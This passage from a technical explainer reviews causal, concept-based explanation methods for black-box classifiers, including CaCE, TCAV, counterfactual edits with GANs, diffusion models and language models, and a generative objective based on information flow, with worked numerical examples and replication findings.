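| Blonde hair, 99% / 50% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Blonde hair, 99% / 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

For the bars and the pasted objects, the reference is the true effect, because Goyal and colleagues could repaint the bar or leave out the object. Dec-CaCE is close to it in every row. EncDec-CaCE is often only about half of the true effect, and in one setting it is 0.04 instead of 0.39. Goyal and colleagues don't explain the shortfall. The encoder's code may still contain some of the original colour, so that flipping the label changes the picture too little.

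The neutral value is about 0.5 for TCAV but 0 for CaCE, because CaCE is a difference between mean outputs. The 0.76 difference between them in the first row is therefore not TCAV's error. A fairer test is whether TCAV gives higher scores when the classifier relies more on the concept, and it does within each dataset in the table.

A result not shown in the table is more damaging for TCAV. Goyal and colleagues trained another bars classifier on a 90/10 split with enough data that its output did not depend on colour at all, so the true effect was zero. Its TCAV score was 1.0, higher than the 0.96 of the classifier with a true effect of 0.47.

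The good results on pasted objects come from a narrow test with a single object, always at the same size and in the same place. Goyal and colleagues also picked two scenes that are easy to confuse, bathrooms and showers, because classifiers for more distinct scenes tended not to use the object. A car that can appear anywhere in a street and at any angle is much harder to add and remove.

The CelebA evidence is weaker still, because nobody knows the true effect of blonde hair. The reference used in its place comes from StarGAN, a GAN that edits chosen attributes of a photograph. EncDec-CaCE agrees with this reference better than Dec-CaCE, but this is partly expected because the reference also compares real test pictures with edited ones. StarGAN and the VAE are also both trained on observed faces, in which hair colour is correlated with other traits, so their estimates could share the same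 error.

The fourth dataset, Colored-MNIST, contains handwritten digits, each with a typical colour. A spread $\sigma$ controls how far the colour of individual pictures varies from the typical one, and the concept is the nearest of 13 colours. The effect here is the absolute change in the class probabilities, averaged over the ten digits. Its maximum is 0.2, because moving all the probability from one digit to another changes two of the ten numbers by 1. The true effect was 0.094 at $\sigma = 0.02$, nearly half of the maximum, and fell to 0.058 at $\sigma = 0.05$. Dec-CaCE was at most 0.003 too high for all seven values of $\sigma$, while the association was about 0.06 too high.

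Estimates were more accurate with a better generative model. On the same digits, a VAE with a convolutional encoder gave estimates 8–49% closer to the truth than one with a simpler encoder.

### Diagnostic tests and assumptions

Outside such controlled datasets, there is no known true effect to compare an estimate with. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks, which they ran on Colored-MNIST. The first uses the class label as the concept. Changing a 3 into a 7 should have a large effect on any decent digit classifier, and the average effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. The second uses a dummy concept assigned at random to half of the pictures. It should have no effect, and the estimate was 0.003.

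They say that passing these tests doesn't make an estimate correct, but failing them suggests that it is badly wrong. The second test in particular doesn't cover the hard case. A random dummy concept is unrelated to everything else in the picture, whereas the method is meant to handle concepts that are strongly correlated with the class. A harder test would use a concept that correlates with the class but that the classifier is known to ignore, like colour in the 90/10 bars.

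The estimates assume that a concept can change alone, that hidden confounding is small, and that the conditional VAE has separated the concept from the rest of the picture. The first assumption fails when concepts exclude each other. For example, a picture can't become a night scene and remain a daytime one. Goyal and colleagues concede that no statistical test can verify the third assumption.

Suppose a bicycle classifier responds to roads but not to cars, and nobody has labelled the roads. If the VAE adds a road in 30% of the cases where it adds a car, and a road raises the probability of "bicycle" by 0.4, the estimated effect of "car" is 0.12 instead of 0. This is the same error that the correlational methods produce. People might spot the extra roads by looking at the decoded pairs, but they could miss other changes that affect the classifier.

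Changing one concept at a time can also miss concepts that matter jointly. If a classifier labels a picture "street" whenever it detects a car or a bicycle, removing only one of them from a picture with both doesn't change the label. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for the smallest sets of concepts whose joint removal changes the prediction. Their method erases concepts from the network's activations, so it requires access to the network's internals but not a decoder.

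### Necessity, sufficiency and links between concepts

An average effect of 0.1 could mean that a concept changes every output slightly or that it reverses one decision in ten. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, count reversed decisions instead. For a binary attribute $A$ with values $a$ (present) and $\hat a$ (absent), and a classifier with a favourable output $y$ and an unfavourable one $\hat y$, they define

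$$\mathrm{NEC} = P\big(\hat y_{A \leftarrow \hat a} \mid a, y\big), \qquad \mathrm{SUF} = P\big(y_{A \leftarrow a} \mid \hat a, \hat y\big).$$

The subscript marks the output after the intervention. Necessity is the chance that a picture with the attribute and a favourable output would lose that output if the attribute were removed. Sufficiency is the chance that a picture with neither the attribute nor a favourable output would gain that output if the attribute were added. If 100 portraits without makeup get the output "unattractive", and adding makeup changes the output to "attractive" for 40 of them, the sufficiency of makeup is 0.4.

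Alipour and colleagues generate the pictures with StyleGAN2, an existing GAN, without retraining it. They add a small network, the shift predictor, which takes a latent code $z$ and the desired attributes and returns a new code $\hat z$. Its training loss has two parts. The first is large if another classifier, trained on CelebA's labels, doesn't detect the desired attributes in the new picture. The second is the distance $\|\hat z - z\|$, which discourages unnecessary changes.

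The method was applied to a classifier that labels faces as attractive or not. Of six attributes, adding makeup or making the face look younger was most often sufficient to change the output from unattractive to attractive. To check the scores, the classifier was replaced with a logistic regression with known coefficients, and the scores broadly matched them. But this regression takes its inputs from an attribute classifier, which seems to be the same one that guides the shift predictor. An edit that fools the attribute classifier without properly changing the face would also pass the check.

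Alipour and colleagues' treatment of related attributes is a bigger problem. The calculation assumes that the six attributes are independent, but editing one often changes others, which they present partly as a sign of realism. The shift predictor approximates $P(z \mid A = \hat a)$, the distribution of codes for faces observed to have the attribute. This is the same as intervening only if the attributes are independent. If women wear more makeup in the data, adding makeup may make a face more feminine, and the score for makeup will include that effect. They admit that their method doesn't effectively separate the attributes and propose a causal model as the remedy.

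Bjøru and colleagues use such a model. They edit CelebA portraits with StarGAN and compute probabilities of sufficiency, letting changes in one concept carry over to others according to a causal graph. When they made the woman in one portrait older but left her hair and glasses unchanged, the classifier still labelled her young, so age has a sufficiency of 0 if the concepts are treated as independent. In the causal model, ageing sometimes brings grey hair or glasses, and edits that included either one did change the label, so the sufficiency of age was 0.121.

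CaCE keeps the other concepts fixed, as the independent calculation does, so it leaves out any influence that passes through them. Including that influence requires the right graph. Bjøru and colleagues built theirs from correlations in the data and used a language model to set the direction of each link. For young women without makeup whom the classifier labelled unattractive, adding makeup had a sufficiency of 0.353 when the concepts were treated as independent and 0.410 with the graph. Part of the difference arises because the graph lets makeup affect whether a nose appears pointy. That effect is plausible in a photograph, but a user would have to accept links like this before trusting the number.

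In the comparison with TCAV, arched eyebrows had the highest TCAV scores of all the concepts for the attractiveness classifier, 0.995 for women and 0.977 for men. Yet adding arched eyebrows changed the output to "attractive" for only 3.4% of the women and 0.3% of the men, while removing them changed it to "attractive" for 21.4% of the men who already had them. Bjøru and colleagues suspect that the TCAV direction includes features that go along with arched eyebrows. That is likely, but the scores also measure different things, since a change can raise the classifier's score for "attractive" without crossing the decision boundary. Without a known true effect, one also can't rule out poor edits by StarGAN.

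### Newer ways to edit the input

Later image models make it possible to do almost literally what Goyal and colleagues imagined with the cars. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, have a multimodal language model name the concepts in a picture, a segmentation model find the pixels of each one, and an inpainting model fill the gap with plausible background. If $\tilde x_i$ is the picture without concept $i$ and $\hat y$ the class originally predicted, the effect is

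$$s_i = f_{\hat y}(x) - f_{\hat y}(\tilde x_i).$$

This method needs only the classifier's output scores, not concept labels for the dataset or access to the classifier's internals. It works for objects and their parts, but not for concepts like age and gender, which don't occupy a region of the image that one could cut out.

On about 15,000 pictures, removing a concept lowered a ResNet-50 classifier's confidence by 47% on average, compared with 44% for an earlier method. Russo and colleagues interpret larger drops as better explanations. But a larger drop may only mean that the method removed more of the picture, and in one example the concepts listed for a photograph of a macaw include "macaw". Russo and colleagues also found that the edited pictures resemble the originals statistically, and conclude that inpainting errors don't cause the drops. The resemblance suggests there are no gross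 errors, but it doesn't show that the classifier ignores the filled-in patches. Removing random regions of the same size would be a more direct control.

Researchers have so far used diffusion models mainly to produce individual counterfactual images. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) lets a user switch concepts on and off while the model generates the image. On CelebA, the edits reversed predictions at least as often as those of earlier diffusion methods and stayed closer to the original images. However, the classifier is part of the generative model, so the method does not provide post-hoc explanations of arbitrary existing classifiers. The edits also preserve correlations between features, which makes the images more realistic but makes it harder to attribute a change in prediction to one concept.

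For text classifiers, a language model can do the editing. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) uses such edits to estimate the effects of 24 concept changes on five models. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies the idea to language models' explanations of their own answers. It changes or removes concepts in a question, estimates how much each one affects the answer, and compares these effects with the reasons the model gives.

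How accurate the effects from such edits appear depends on the texts they are compared with. On restaurant reviews that people had rewritten by hand, language-model edits did better than matching, which looks for an existing text that has the new concept value and is otherwise similar. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) found that matching did better on medical posts, job applications and interviews with nurses. They generated these texts from causal models they had written, so they could change a concept, let the consequences follow, and generate the text again with everything else fixed. For example, if gender affects education in the model, changing an applicant's gender may also change her degree.

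Against this reference, language-model edits had an average error of 0.55 and the best matching method 0.34, where 0 is perfect. When the task was to tell which of two concept changes had the larger effect on an output, the edits were right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing, and matching was right 74% of the time. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models imitate how a person would edit a text, which isn't necessarily how the text would have differed if the concept had been different. The comparison somewhat favours matching, because its candidate texts come from the same artificial process as the reference.

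*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) checks each edit before using it, to catch bad ones. A language model changes "mushy papaya" to "firm papaya", for example, then labels the new sentence to confirm that the texture has changed and the colour hasn't. Goyal and colleagues' estimators have no such check on individual pictures. The check covers only the concepts on the list, and it can be lenient. The papaya example allows one unintended change, and colour is the only other concept, so an edit that also changed the colour would still pass.

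## Learning factors without labels: the training objective

Goyal and colleagues' estimators need labelled concepts, but O'Shaughnessy and colleagues train a decoder without them. The decoder's latent factors fall into two groups. Changing the causal factors, $\alpha$, should change the classifier's output, while the noncausal factors, $\beta$, only help the decoder draw realistic pictures. For the classifier that sorts coloured shapes by colour, training should end with colour in $\alpha$ and shape in $\beta$, even though the program receives no labels for either.

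With $K$ causal and $L$ noncausal factors, the decoder $g$ turns a list of $K + L$ numbers into a picture. Training searches for the decoder that maximises

$$\mathcal{C}(\alpha, Y) + \lambda \cdot \mathcal{D}\big(p(g(\alpha, \beta)),\, p(X)\big).$$

$\mathcal{C}$ is the causal influence of $\alpha$ on the classifier's output $Y$. $\mathcal{D}$ grows as the distribution of decoded pictures gets closer to that of the real pictures $X$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The classifier never changes. If we dropped $\mathcal{D}$, the decoder could raise $\mathcal{C}$ by drawing any pattern that flips the class, even one that didn't resemble the data. Dropping $\mathcal{C}$ would leave an ordinary generative model in which nothing distinguishes $\alpha$ from $\beta$. For pictures, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use a VAE, so $\mathcal{D}$ is the usual lower bound on $\log p(x)$.

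### From the causal graph to mutual information

The causal graph behind $\mathcal{C}$ is a short chain:

$$(\alpha, \beta) \to X \to Y.$$

The factors produce the picture, and the picture produces the classifier's output $Y$. Because $Y$ is not the true class, if the classifier mistakes a sloppy 3 for an 8, the explanation has to treat it as an 8. Both groups of factors have the same place in the graph and differ only in their role in the objective.

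The measure of influence is information flow. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, obtained it by taking the formula for mutual information and replacing observed distributions with intervened ones:

$$I(\alpha \to Y) = \int p(\alpha) \sum_y p(y \mid do(\alpha)) \log \frac{p(y \mid do(\alpha))}{\int p(\alpha')\, p(y \mid do(\alpha'))\, d\alpha'}\, d\alpha.$$

The information flow is how far the distribution of outputs lies from the overall mix when the factor is forced to a drawn value of $\alpha$, averaged over all draws. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats.

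Information flow and mutual information differ only when setting $\alpha$ and observing it lead to different outputs. As with shape and colour, observing $\alpha$ weights the values of $\beta$ by $p(\beta \mid \alpha)$, whereas setting $\alpha$ weights them by $p(\beta)$. A VAE's prior draws every factor independently, so the two weightings are the same and $I(\alpha \to Y) = I(\alpha; Y)$. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues therefore use mutual information as $\mathcal{C}$.

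Ay and Polani give an example of what happens without independence. Two variables both copy the same fair coin. You can work out either one from the other, so their mutual information is 1 bit, but setting one has no effect on the other, so the information flow between them is 0.

When O'Shaughnessy and colleagues submitted their paper to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2020, all four reviewers commented on this step. One objected that mutual information measures association and that no such measure can measure causation, and maintained this after reading the authors' response. Another said that a graph in which every factor is a starting point makes the do-operator trivial. The other two thought that the equality was closer to an observation than a result, and that "informative" was a better word than "causal". Summarizing the reviews, the area chair leaned towards accepting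 the paper but felt that it didn't really need causality, and asked for a clearer explanation of why mutual information suits the purpose.

The published paper justifies the causal reading with the derivation above, but warns that this reading depends on the modelling decisions, because mutual information is in general a correlational measure. $I(\alpha;Y)$ can still support a causal claim here, because association does measure causation in a randomised trial, and training resembles one. The computer draws $\alpha$ at random, independently of $\beta$, and records what the classifier does with the resulting picture. It is harder to answer the milder objection that the causal language is unnecessary, since the program would run in exactly the same way without it. The derivation does, however, explain when $I(\alpha;Y)$ would be misleading.

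The trial also uses decoded pictures, not real ones. For the lopsided dataset of mostly red circles and blue squares, a decoder with independent factors for colour and shape would draw far too many blue circles, and $\mathcal{D}$ would penalise it. To match the data while keeping its factors independent, the decoder has to divide up the variation differently, perhaps with one factor that usually changes both colour and shape. The causal statement about that factor would be correct, but the factor wouldn't be colour. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that priors which encourage independence more strongly would make the graph more credible. Such priors help when the encoder uses correlated codes, but they can't make colour and shape independent in the data.

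### What the average causal effect can miss

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues reject the average causal effect, the measure behind CaCE, because it captures only changes in the mean. Suppose a classifier flags badly exposed photographs, and let $\alpha$ be brightness, with the values −1 (dark), 0 (normal) and 1 (bright) equally common. The probabilities of a flag at these values are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, respectively. The average effect of going from dark to bright is $0.9 - 0.9 = 0$, even though the classifier's output depends on brightness.

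Mutual information takes in all three values. The overall probability of a flag is 0.633, which gives an entropy of 0.657 nats. Once we know the brightness, the remaining entropy is 0.325 nats whatever its value, so

$$I(\alpha; Y) = 0.657 - 0.325 \approx 0.33 \text{ nats}.$$

Comparing either extreme with 0 gives an effect of 0.8, so the example is weaker evidence against the average effect than it seems. Goyal and colleagues' formula for a concept with several values also gives 0.8 if the base value is 0. The average effect fails here only if someone compares the wrong two values. That is a real risk with a learned factor, because nobody knows beforehand which values are interesting.

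If both the factor and the output are binary, the average effect is zero exactly when the mutual information is zero. There is only one comparison to make, and a single probability fixes the output's whole distribution, so both measures are zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, point out that with other outputs an intervention can reduce uncertainty without changing the mean. For example, suppose one setting of a switch always gives a score of 1, and the other gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. The mean is 1 either way, even though the switch changes the distribution. For a classifier, computing the effect on each class probability separately avoids this problem.

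Simoes and colleagues study another causal version of mutual information, the drop in the entropy of $Y$ after an intervention. Unlike information flow, it can be negative, because forcing a variable to a value sometimes makes the outcome less predictable. Here the factors are independent and the interventions are drawn from the prior, so both measures reduce to $I(\alpha; Y)$.

Mutual information also has drawbacks: it has no sign, and its size is hard to relate to changes in probability. If a binary factor takes its two values equally often and moves the probability of a class from 0.5 to 0.6, the mutual information is 0.005 nats. If it moves the probability from 0 to 0.1, the mutual information is 0.036 nats, about seven times as much, even though the probability changes by the same amount.

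The objective also depends on how often each value occurs. Suppose one picture in a thousand carries a watermark that decides the class. The information between watermark and output can't exceed the entropy of the watermark, about 0.008 nats, so giving the watermark a causal factor would barely improve the objective, even though the watermark's average causal effect could be close to 1. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) consider using the capacity of the channel from cause to effect, which would count rare values fully. They prefer mutual information because one can hardly estimate the effect of rare values from sparse data. That is sensible for general statistics, but a rare trigger may be exactly what someone auditing a classifier needs to find.

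### Influence through combinations of factors

Now let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let $Y$ be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Changing $\alpha$ always changes $Y$. But averaged over $\beta$, the probability that $Y = 1$ is one half whether $\alpha$ is 0 or 1, so the average effect of $\alpha$ is 0. The mutual information $I(\alpha; Y)$ is also 0. Only the conditional mutual information $I(\alpha; Y \mid \beta) = \log 2$, which holds $\beta$ fixed, reflects the influence of $\alpha$.

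O'Shaughnessy and colleagues cite Janzing and colleagues for the limits of the average causal effect, which Janzing and colleagues use XOR to rule out. In citing them, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues don't mention that Janzing and colleagues also reject information flow, partly because of XOR. To compute their own measure, Janzing and colleagues cut the arrow from a cause to its effect, feed the effect random values of that cause instead, and calculate how much the joint distribution changes. When the causes are independent, this measure equals the conditional mutual information, which is $\log 2$ for XOR.

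O'Shaughnessy and colleagues discuss the conditional measure as one of three variants of $\mathcal{C}$. The variants differ in whether they condition on the other factors or average over them, and in whether they treat the causal factors jointly or one at a time. The last two columns of this table give each variant's value for XOR with one causal and one noncausal factor as inputs, and with two causal factors.

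| Variant | Formula | XOR of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | XOR of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, unconditional (the one they use) | $I(\alpha; Y)$ | 0 | $\log 2$ |
| Joint, conditional | $I(\alpha; Y \mid \beta)$ | $\log 2$ | $\log 2$ |
| Independent, unconditional | average of $I(\alpha_i; Y)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Independent, conditional | average of $I(\alpha_i; Y \mid \text{all other factors})$ | $\log 2$ | $\log 2$ |

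The joint form thus detects combinations of causal factors, which the one-at-a-time form can miss. A combination of a causal and a noncausal factor escapes it unless one conditions on $\beta$. The two joint variants differ by

$$I(\alpha; Y \mid \beta) = I(\alpha; Y) + I(\alpha; \beta \mid Y).$$

(The left side of the paper's proposition has the symbol for the independent, conditional variant, but the proof is for the joint one.) The extra term measures how strongly $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on each other once we know the output. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues illustrate this dependence with an auction where paintings sell if they are beautiful or historically valuable. The two qualities may be unrelated overall, but if we learn that a sold painting has no historical value, we infer that it is probably beautiful.

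Maximising the conditional measure would reward this kind of entanglement between causal and noncausal factors. They see no reason to want such entanglement, since learned factors needn't correspond to meaningful qualities like beauty.

XOR also provides another argument for using $I(\alpha; Y)$ rather than the conditional measure $I(\alpha; Y \mid \beta)$, because the method learns its factors instead of being given them. Suppose the classifier outputs 0 for red circles and blue squares and 1 for blue circles and red squares, with all four equally common. If $\alpha$ is shape and $\beta$ is colour, then $I(\alpha; Y) = 0$. But the decoder can also use $\alpha$ to choose between the two pairs and $\beta$ to set the colour. It still draws the same four pictures equally often, and the factors are still independent, but $I(\alpha; Y)$ rises to $\log 2$. The conditional measure is $\log 2$ under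 both arrangements, so it gives no reason to prefer the second, in which $\beta$ has no influence on the classifier's output. The failure of $I(\alpha; Y)$ to detect shape's effect in the first arrangement therefore matters less for training than for judging a fixed set of factors.

The drawback is that $\alpha$ is hard to interpret visually, because its effect on the image depends on $\beta$. With $\beta$ set to red, raising $\alpha$ turns a circle into a square, and with $\beta$ set to blue, it turns a square into a circle. A person who sees only the red row would conclude that squares get the output 1.

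### A case with an exact solution

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues work out the optimum for a model simple enough to solve by hand. The "pictures" are points $x$ in ordinary space, drawn from a round bell curve with variance 1 in every direction. The decoder is linear:

$$g(\alpha, \beta) = w_\alpha \alpha + W_\beta \beta + \varepsilon.$$

Here $w_\alpha$ is the direction in which a single causal factor moves the point, the columns of $W_\beta$ are the directions of the noncausal factors, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\gamma$. The classifier has a flat decision boundary, $P(Y = 1 \mid x) = \Phi(a^T x)$, where $\Phi$ is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the normal distribution and $a$ is an arrow at right angles to the boundary. For a fixed $\alpha$, averaging over $\beta$ and the noise gives

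$$P(Y = 1 \mid \alpha) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha\, a^T w_\alpha}{\sqrt{1 + \|W_\beta^T a\|^2 + \gamma \|a\|^2}}\right).$$

The numerator measures how strongly $\alpha$ moves points towards or away from the boundary. The denominator grows with everything that obscures this effect, including any noncausal factor that also moves points across the boundary.

In a two-dimensional example with $a = (3, 0)$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, each factor direction has length $\sqrt{0.9}$, so the factor contributes a variance of 0.9 and the noise contributes the remaining 0.1. If $w_\alpha$ points along $a$ and $w_\beta$ is perpendicular to it, the fraction at $\alpha = 1$ is $2.85 / 1.38 = 2.06$. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees lowers the numerator to 2.01 and raises the denominator to 2.44, because $\beta$ now also moves points across the boundary.

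| Angle between $w_\alpha$ and $a$ | $P(Y=1)$ at $\alpha = 1$ | $I(\alpha; Y)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.98 | 0.38 nats |
| 45° | 0.80 | 0.15 nats |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0 |

Even the best direction scores well below the maximum of 0.69 nats, because many draws of $\alpha$ fall near zero, where the classifier gives the two classes similar probabilities.

All three rows match the data equally well because a round cloud looks the same after rotation. $\mathcal{D}$ is therefore the same for all three, and only $\mathcal{C}$ selects the direction of $a$. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that this holds in any number of dimensions, with one causal factor and the rest noncausal. For every $\lambda > 0$, the objective is largest when $w_\alpha$ is parallel to $a$ and the noncausal directions are perpendicular to $a$ and to one another. $w_\alpha$ may still point the opposite way from $a$, because reversing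 it does not change the mutual information.

At this optimum the noncausal factors have no effect whatever on the classifier. One of the reviewers asked whether anything guarantees that for data that don't follow a bell curve, and nothing does. The information that all the factors together carry about the output splits into

$$I(\alpha, \beta; Y) = I(\alpha; Y) + I(\beta; Y \mid \alpha).$$

The objective rewards $\alpha$'s influence on the classifier's output but doesn't penalise $\beta$'s. $\beta$ therefore loses influence only to the extent that $\alpha$ captures the information that determines the output. The paper states that the classifier "by construction" uses only features controlled by $\alpha$. For neural networks, training aims for this but doesn't guarantee it, so one has to measure the information flow from each $\beta_i$ afterwards to see how nearly it was achieved.

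### What the weight λ trades off

The two terms of the objective agree for the flat boundary but conflict for the "and" classifier, which gives a high probability to $Y = 1$ only when both coordinates of $x$ are positive. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues explain this classifier with two causal factors and no noncausal ones.

Suppose there is no noise and the boundaries are sharp. If the two factor directions are perpendicular, the decoded points fill the plane like the real ones, and a quarter of them have two positive coordinates. The factors fully determine the output, so $\mathcal{C}$ equals the output's entropy, 0.56 nats. If both factors instead push along the diagonal, every decoded point lies on it and half have two positive coordinates. The influence $\mathcal{C}$ then rises to 0.69, even though the decoded points no longer match the real data.

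Suppose the classifier detects objects that are both large and bright. A decoder on the diagonal draws only large, bright objects and small, dim ones. Someone watching its sweep would see size and brightness change together as the class flips, but would not learn how the classifier labels a small, bright object.

The data term prevents this if its weight $\lambda$ is large enough. In the paper's simulations, both directions lie close to the diagonal when $\lambda$ is small and move apart symmetrically as it grows. If $\lambda$ is too large, training produces a good generative model, but the classifier hardly influences it.

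### Estimating the influence, and the access it takes

Neither $I(\alpha; Y)$ nor its gradient has a closed formula once neural networks are involved, so the program estimates it afresh at every training step:

1. Draw $N_\alpha$ values of $\alpha$ from the prior.
2. For each of them, draw $N_\beta$ values of $\beta$, decode every pair into a picture and run the pictures through the classifier.
3. Average the class probabilities over the draws of $\beta$. This approximates $p(y \mid \alpha)$.
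4. Average these results over the draws of $\alpha$ to approximate $p(y)$.
5. Subtract the mean entropy of the distributions in step 3 from the entropy of the distribution in step 4.

Suppose we take two draws of each, and the probability of class 1 is 0.9 and 0.7 for the first $\alpha$, and 0.1 and 0.3 for the second. The averages are 0.8 and 0.2, and the overall probability is 0.5. The estimate is $0.693 - 0.500 = 0.19$ nats.

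O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use 100 draws of $\alpha$ and 25 of $\beta$ for the digits 3 and 8. Each training step therefore decodes 2,500 pictures, or 20 million over 8,000 steps, while the VAE term uses only 64 real pictures per step. The estimate of $\alpha$'s influence runs slightly high. Even if the class depends entirely on $\beta$, the class proportions among 25 draws will vary by chance from one value of $\alpha$ to the next, and this variation looks like an effect of $\alpha$. For two classes this adds about 0.02 nats, which is small next to the maximum of 0.69 but matters when a factor's measured influence is tiny.

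Training the decoder requires the classifier's input gradients as well as its class probabilities, because the gradients measure how a small change in a decoded picture would change those probabilities. If a service returned only probabilities, one could estimate the gradients crudely by changing each pixel slightly in turn. For pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, this would take 784 extra queries per picture, or about two million per training step.

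The method also needs images. One reviewer thought this impractical because the owners of a classifier often keep its training data confidential. According to the paper, any dataset can be used, and the explanation then covers the aspects that vary in that dataset. An aspect that never varies there can't appear in a factor, even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

### Choosing the number of factors

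The user has to set $K$, $L$ and $\lambda$. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues think of training as a constrained problem, in which the decoder should gain as much influence as it can without becoming worse at matching the data. Their procedure follows from this:

1. Start without causal factors. Train on $\mathcal{D}$ alone and add noncausal factors until $\mathcal{D}$ stops improving. This fixes the total number of factors.
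2. Turn one noncausal factor into a causal one and raise $\lambda$ until $\mathcal{D}$ is back near its value from step 1.
3. Repeat step 2 until $\mathcal{C}$ stops growing, and keep the settings from just before that point.

Verhoeven, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Replication Study of 'Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers'*, reproduced the main claims of the original paper but found no code for this procedure and no definition of when a value has stopped growing or come near another, so they had to invent both. They declared a plateau when the next step reversed the trend, and accepted $\mathcal{D}$ if it came within 5% of its target or closer than the next step would bring it. $\lambda$ started at 0.001 and grew by a factor of about 3.2 each time. Their reproduction of the image results used the original paper's values of $K$, $L$ and $\lambda$, so its success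 doesn't show that someone starting from scratch would arrive at those values.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used one causal and seven noncausal factors for a classifier that tells 3 from 8, two of each for the digits 1, 4 and 9, and two causal and four noncausal factors for three kinds of clothing. In each case, the number of causal factors is one less than the number of classes. Three cases are weak evidence, but a pattern like this is to be expected because the procedure stops when another factor adds no information about the output. With two classes, a single factor that tracks the output already carries all of that information. If a zebra classifier relied on stripes, mane and grassland, one causal factor could change all three together, and the procedure would stop there. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that the causal factors were coarse-grained and impossible to name, and the stopping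 rule probably contributes to that.

The value of $\mathcal{C}$ can also help in choosing the decoder's size. For the clothing classifier, $\mathcal{C}$ reached 1.03 nats, and the maximum for three equally common classes is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ nats. The remaining uncertainty is at most 0.07 nats, or 0.1 bits. In this range, the chance of guessing the output wrongly from $\alpha$ is at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits, so at most 5%. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call this a certificate that the explainer has sufficient capacity, and say that the causal factors explain at least 95% of the classifier's behaviour.

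The 95% applies to pictures that the decoder generates, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. With networks of 8 filters per layer instead of 64, the causal factor still changed the class and the noncausal one still didn't, but the decoded pictures only loosely resembled the training pictures. A high $\mathcal{C}$ reveals little about the classifier's behaviour on real data unless $\mathcal{D}$ is also good.

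Two reviewers worried about larger problems, where the classifier depends on many factors or the explainer might have to be as big as the classifier. Verhoeven and colleagues tried the method on a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative with 84% accuracy. Text VAEs often ignore their code, and the remedy was so slow that also estimating $I(\alpha; Y)$ at every step would have been impractical. They therefore trained an ordinary text VAE and added the causal term only during final fine-tuning. The causal and noncausal factors didn't separate. They attribute this to the difficulty of fine-tuning, but because the causal term was added so late, the attempt gives little evidence about whether the full objective would work on text.

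## Showing a factor through the decoder

To find out what a learned factor stands for, someone has to change it, decode the result and look at it.

### Making and reading a factor sweep

For a classifier that tells 3 from 8, a sweep takes four steps:

1. Encode a real picture, keeping the encoder's mean for each factor as the picture's code.
2. Copy the code several times and change the same factor by a different amount in each copy.
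3. Decode all the copies into pictures.
4. Run the classifier on each picture and colour its border according to the predicted class.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues stack the rows from several pictures into a grid, with the unchanged reconstructions in the middle column. Under the factor's prior, 95% of values lie between about −2 and 2, so a sweep over that range is enough to show nearly everything the factor does in pictures drawn from the model.

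Suppose a picture of a 3 has $\alpha = -1.5$. As $\alpha$ goes from −2 to 2 in steps of 1, the classifier's probability for "8" is 0.01, 0.03, 0.35, 0.96 and 0.99. The class changes between 0 and 1, at about 0.25 if the probability rises linearly there. The local explanation is that the classifier labels the picture a 3 because of its $\alpha$, and that raising $\alpha$ by about 1.75 would change the label to 8. The picture's noncausal values describe features such as slant and thickness, which should not have affected the label.

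A global reading compares many rows for the same factor. If the class changes near 0.25 for thick and thin digits alike, the factor has a similar effect across the data. If some rows change in the opposite direction or not at all, its effect depends on the other factors. A grid has room for only a few rows, so it is safer to sweep the factor for every validation picture and count how many change class.

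Verhoeven and colleagues label each column with the amount added to the picture's own value of $\alpha$, so two pictures in the same column can have different values of $\alpha$. If the boundary is at 0.25, a 3 that starts at −1.5 changes class in the +2 column, while one that starts at −0.5 changes in the +1 column. The border colours therefore change in different columns for different rows, even though the boundary is the same in every row.

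### The digit and clothing experiments

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to tell 3s from 8s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its test accuracy was 99.6%. With $\lambda = 0.05$ for the explainer, sweeping $\alpha$ turned 3s into 8s and back, while slant and thickness stayed much the same. Sweeping the noncausal factors changed the style of the digits but not the class.

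For the digits 1, 4 and 9, with $\lambda = 0.1$, they also made finer sweeps around the points where the class changes. In one sweep, the left branch of a 4 gradually completes the loop of a 9 while the stem stays fixed. In Verhoeven and colleagues' replication, the same factor then turns the 9 into a 1.

The third classifier sorts T-shirts, dresses and coats from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format, with a test accuracy of 95.2%. $\lambda$ was again 0.05. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also measured the information flow from each factor separately, averaging over the others. The flow was high for both causal factors and low for the noncausal ones, though they give the values only as a bar chart. Verhoeven and colleagues found the same pattern for the clothes and for both sets of digits.

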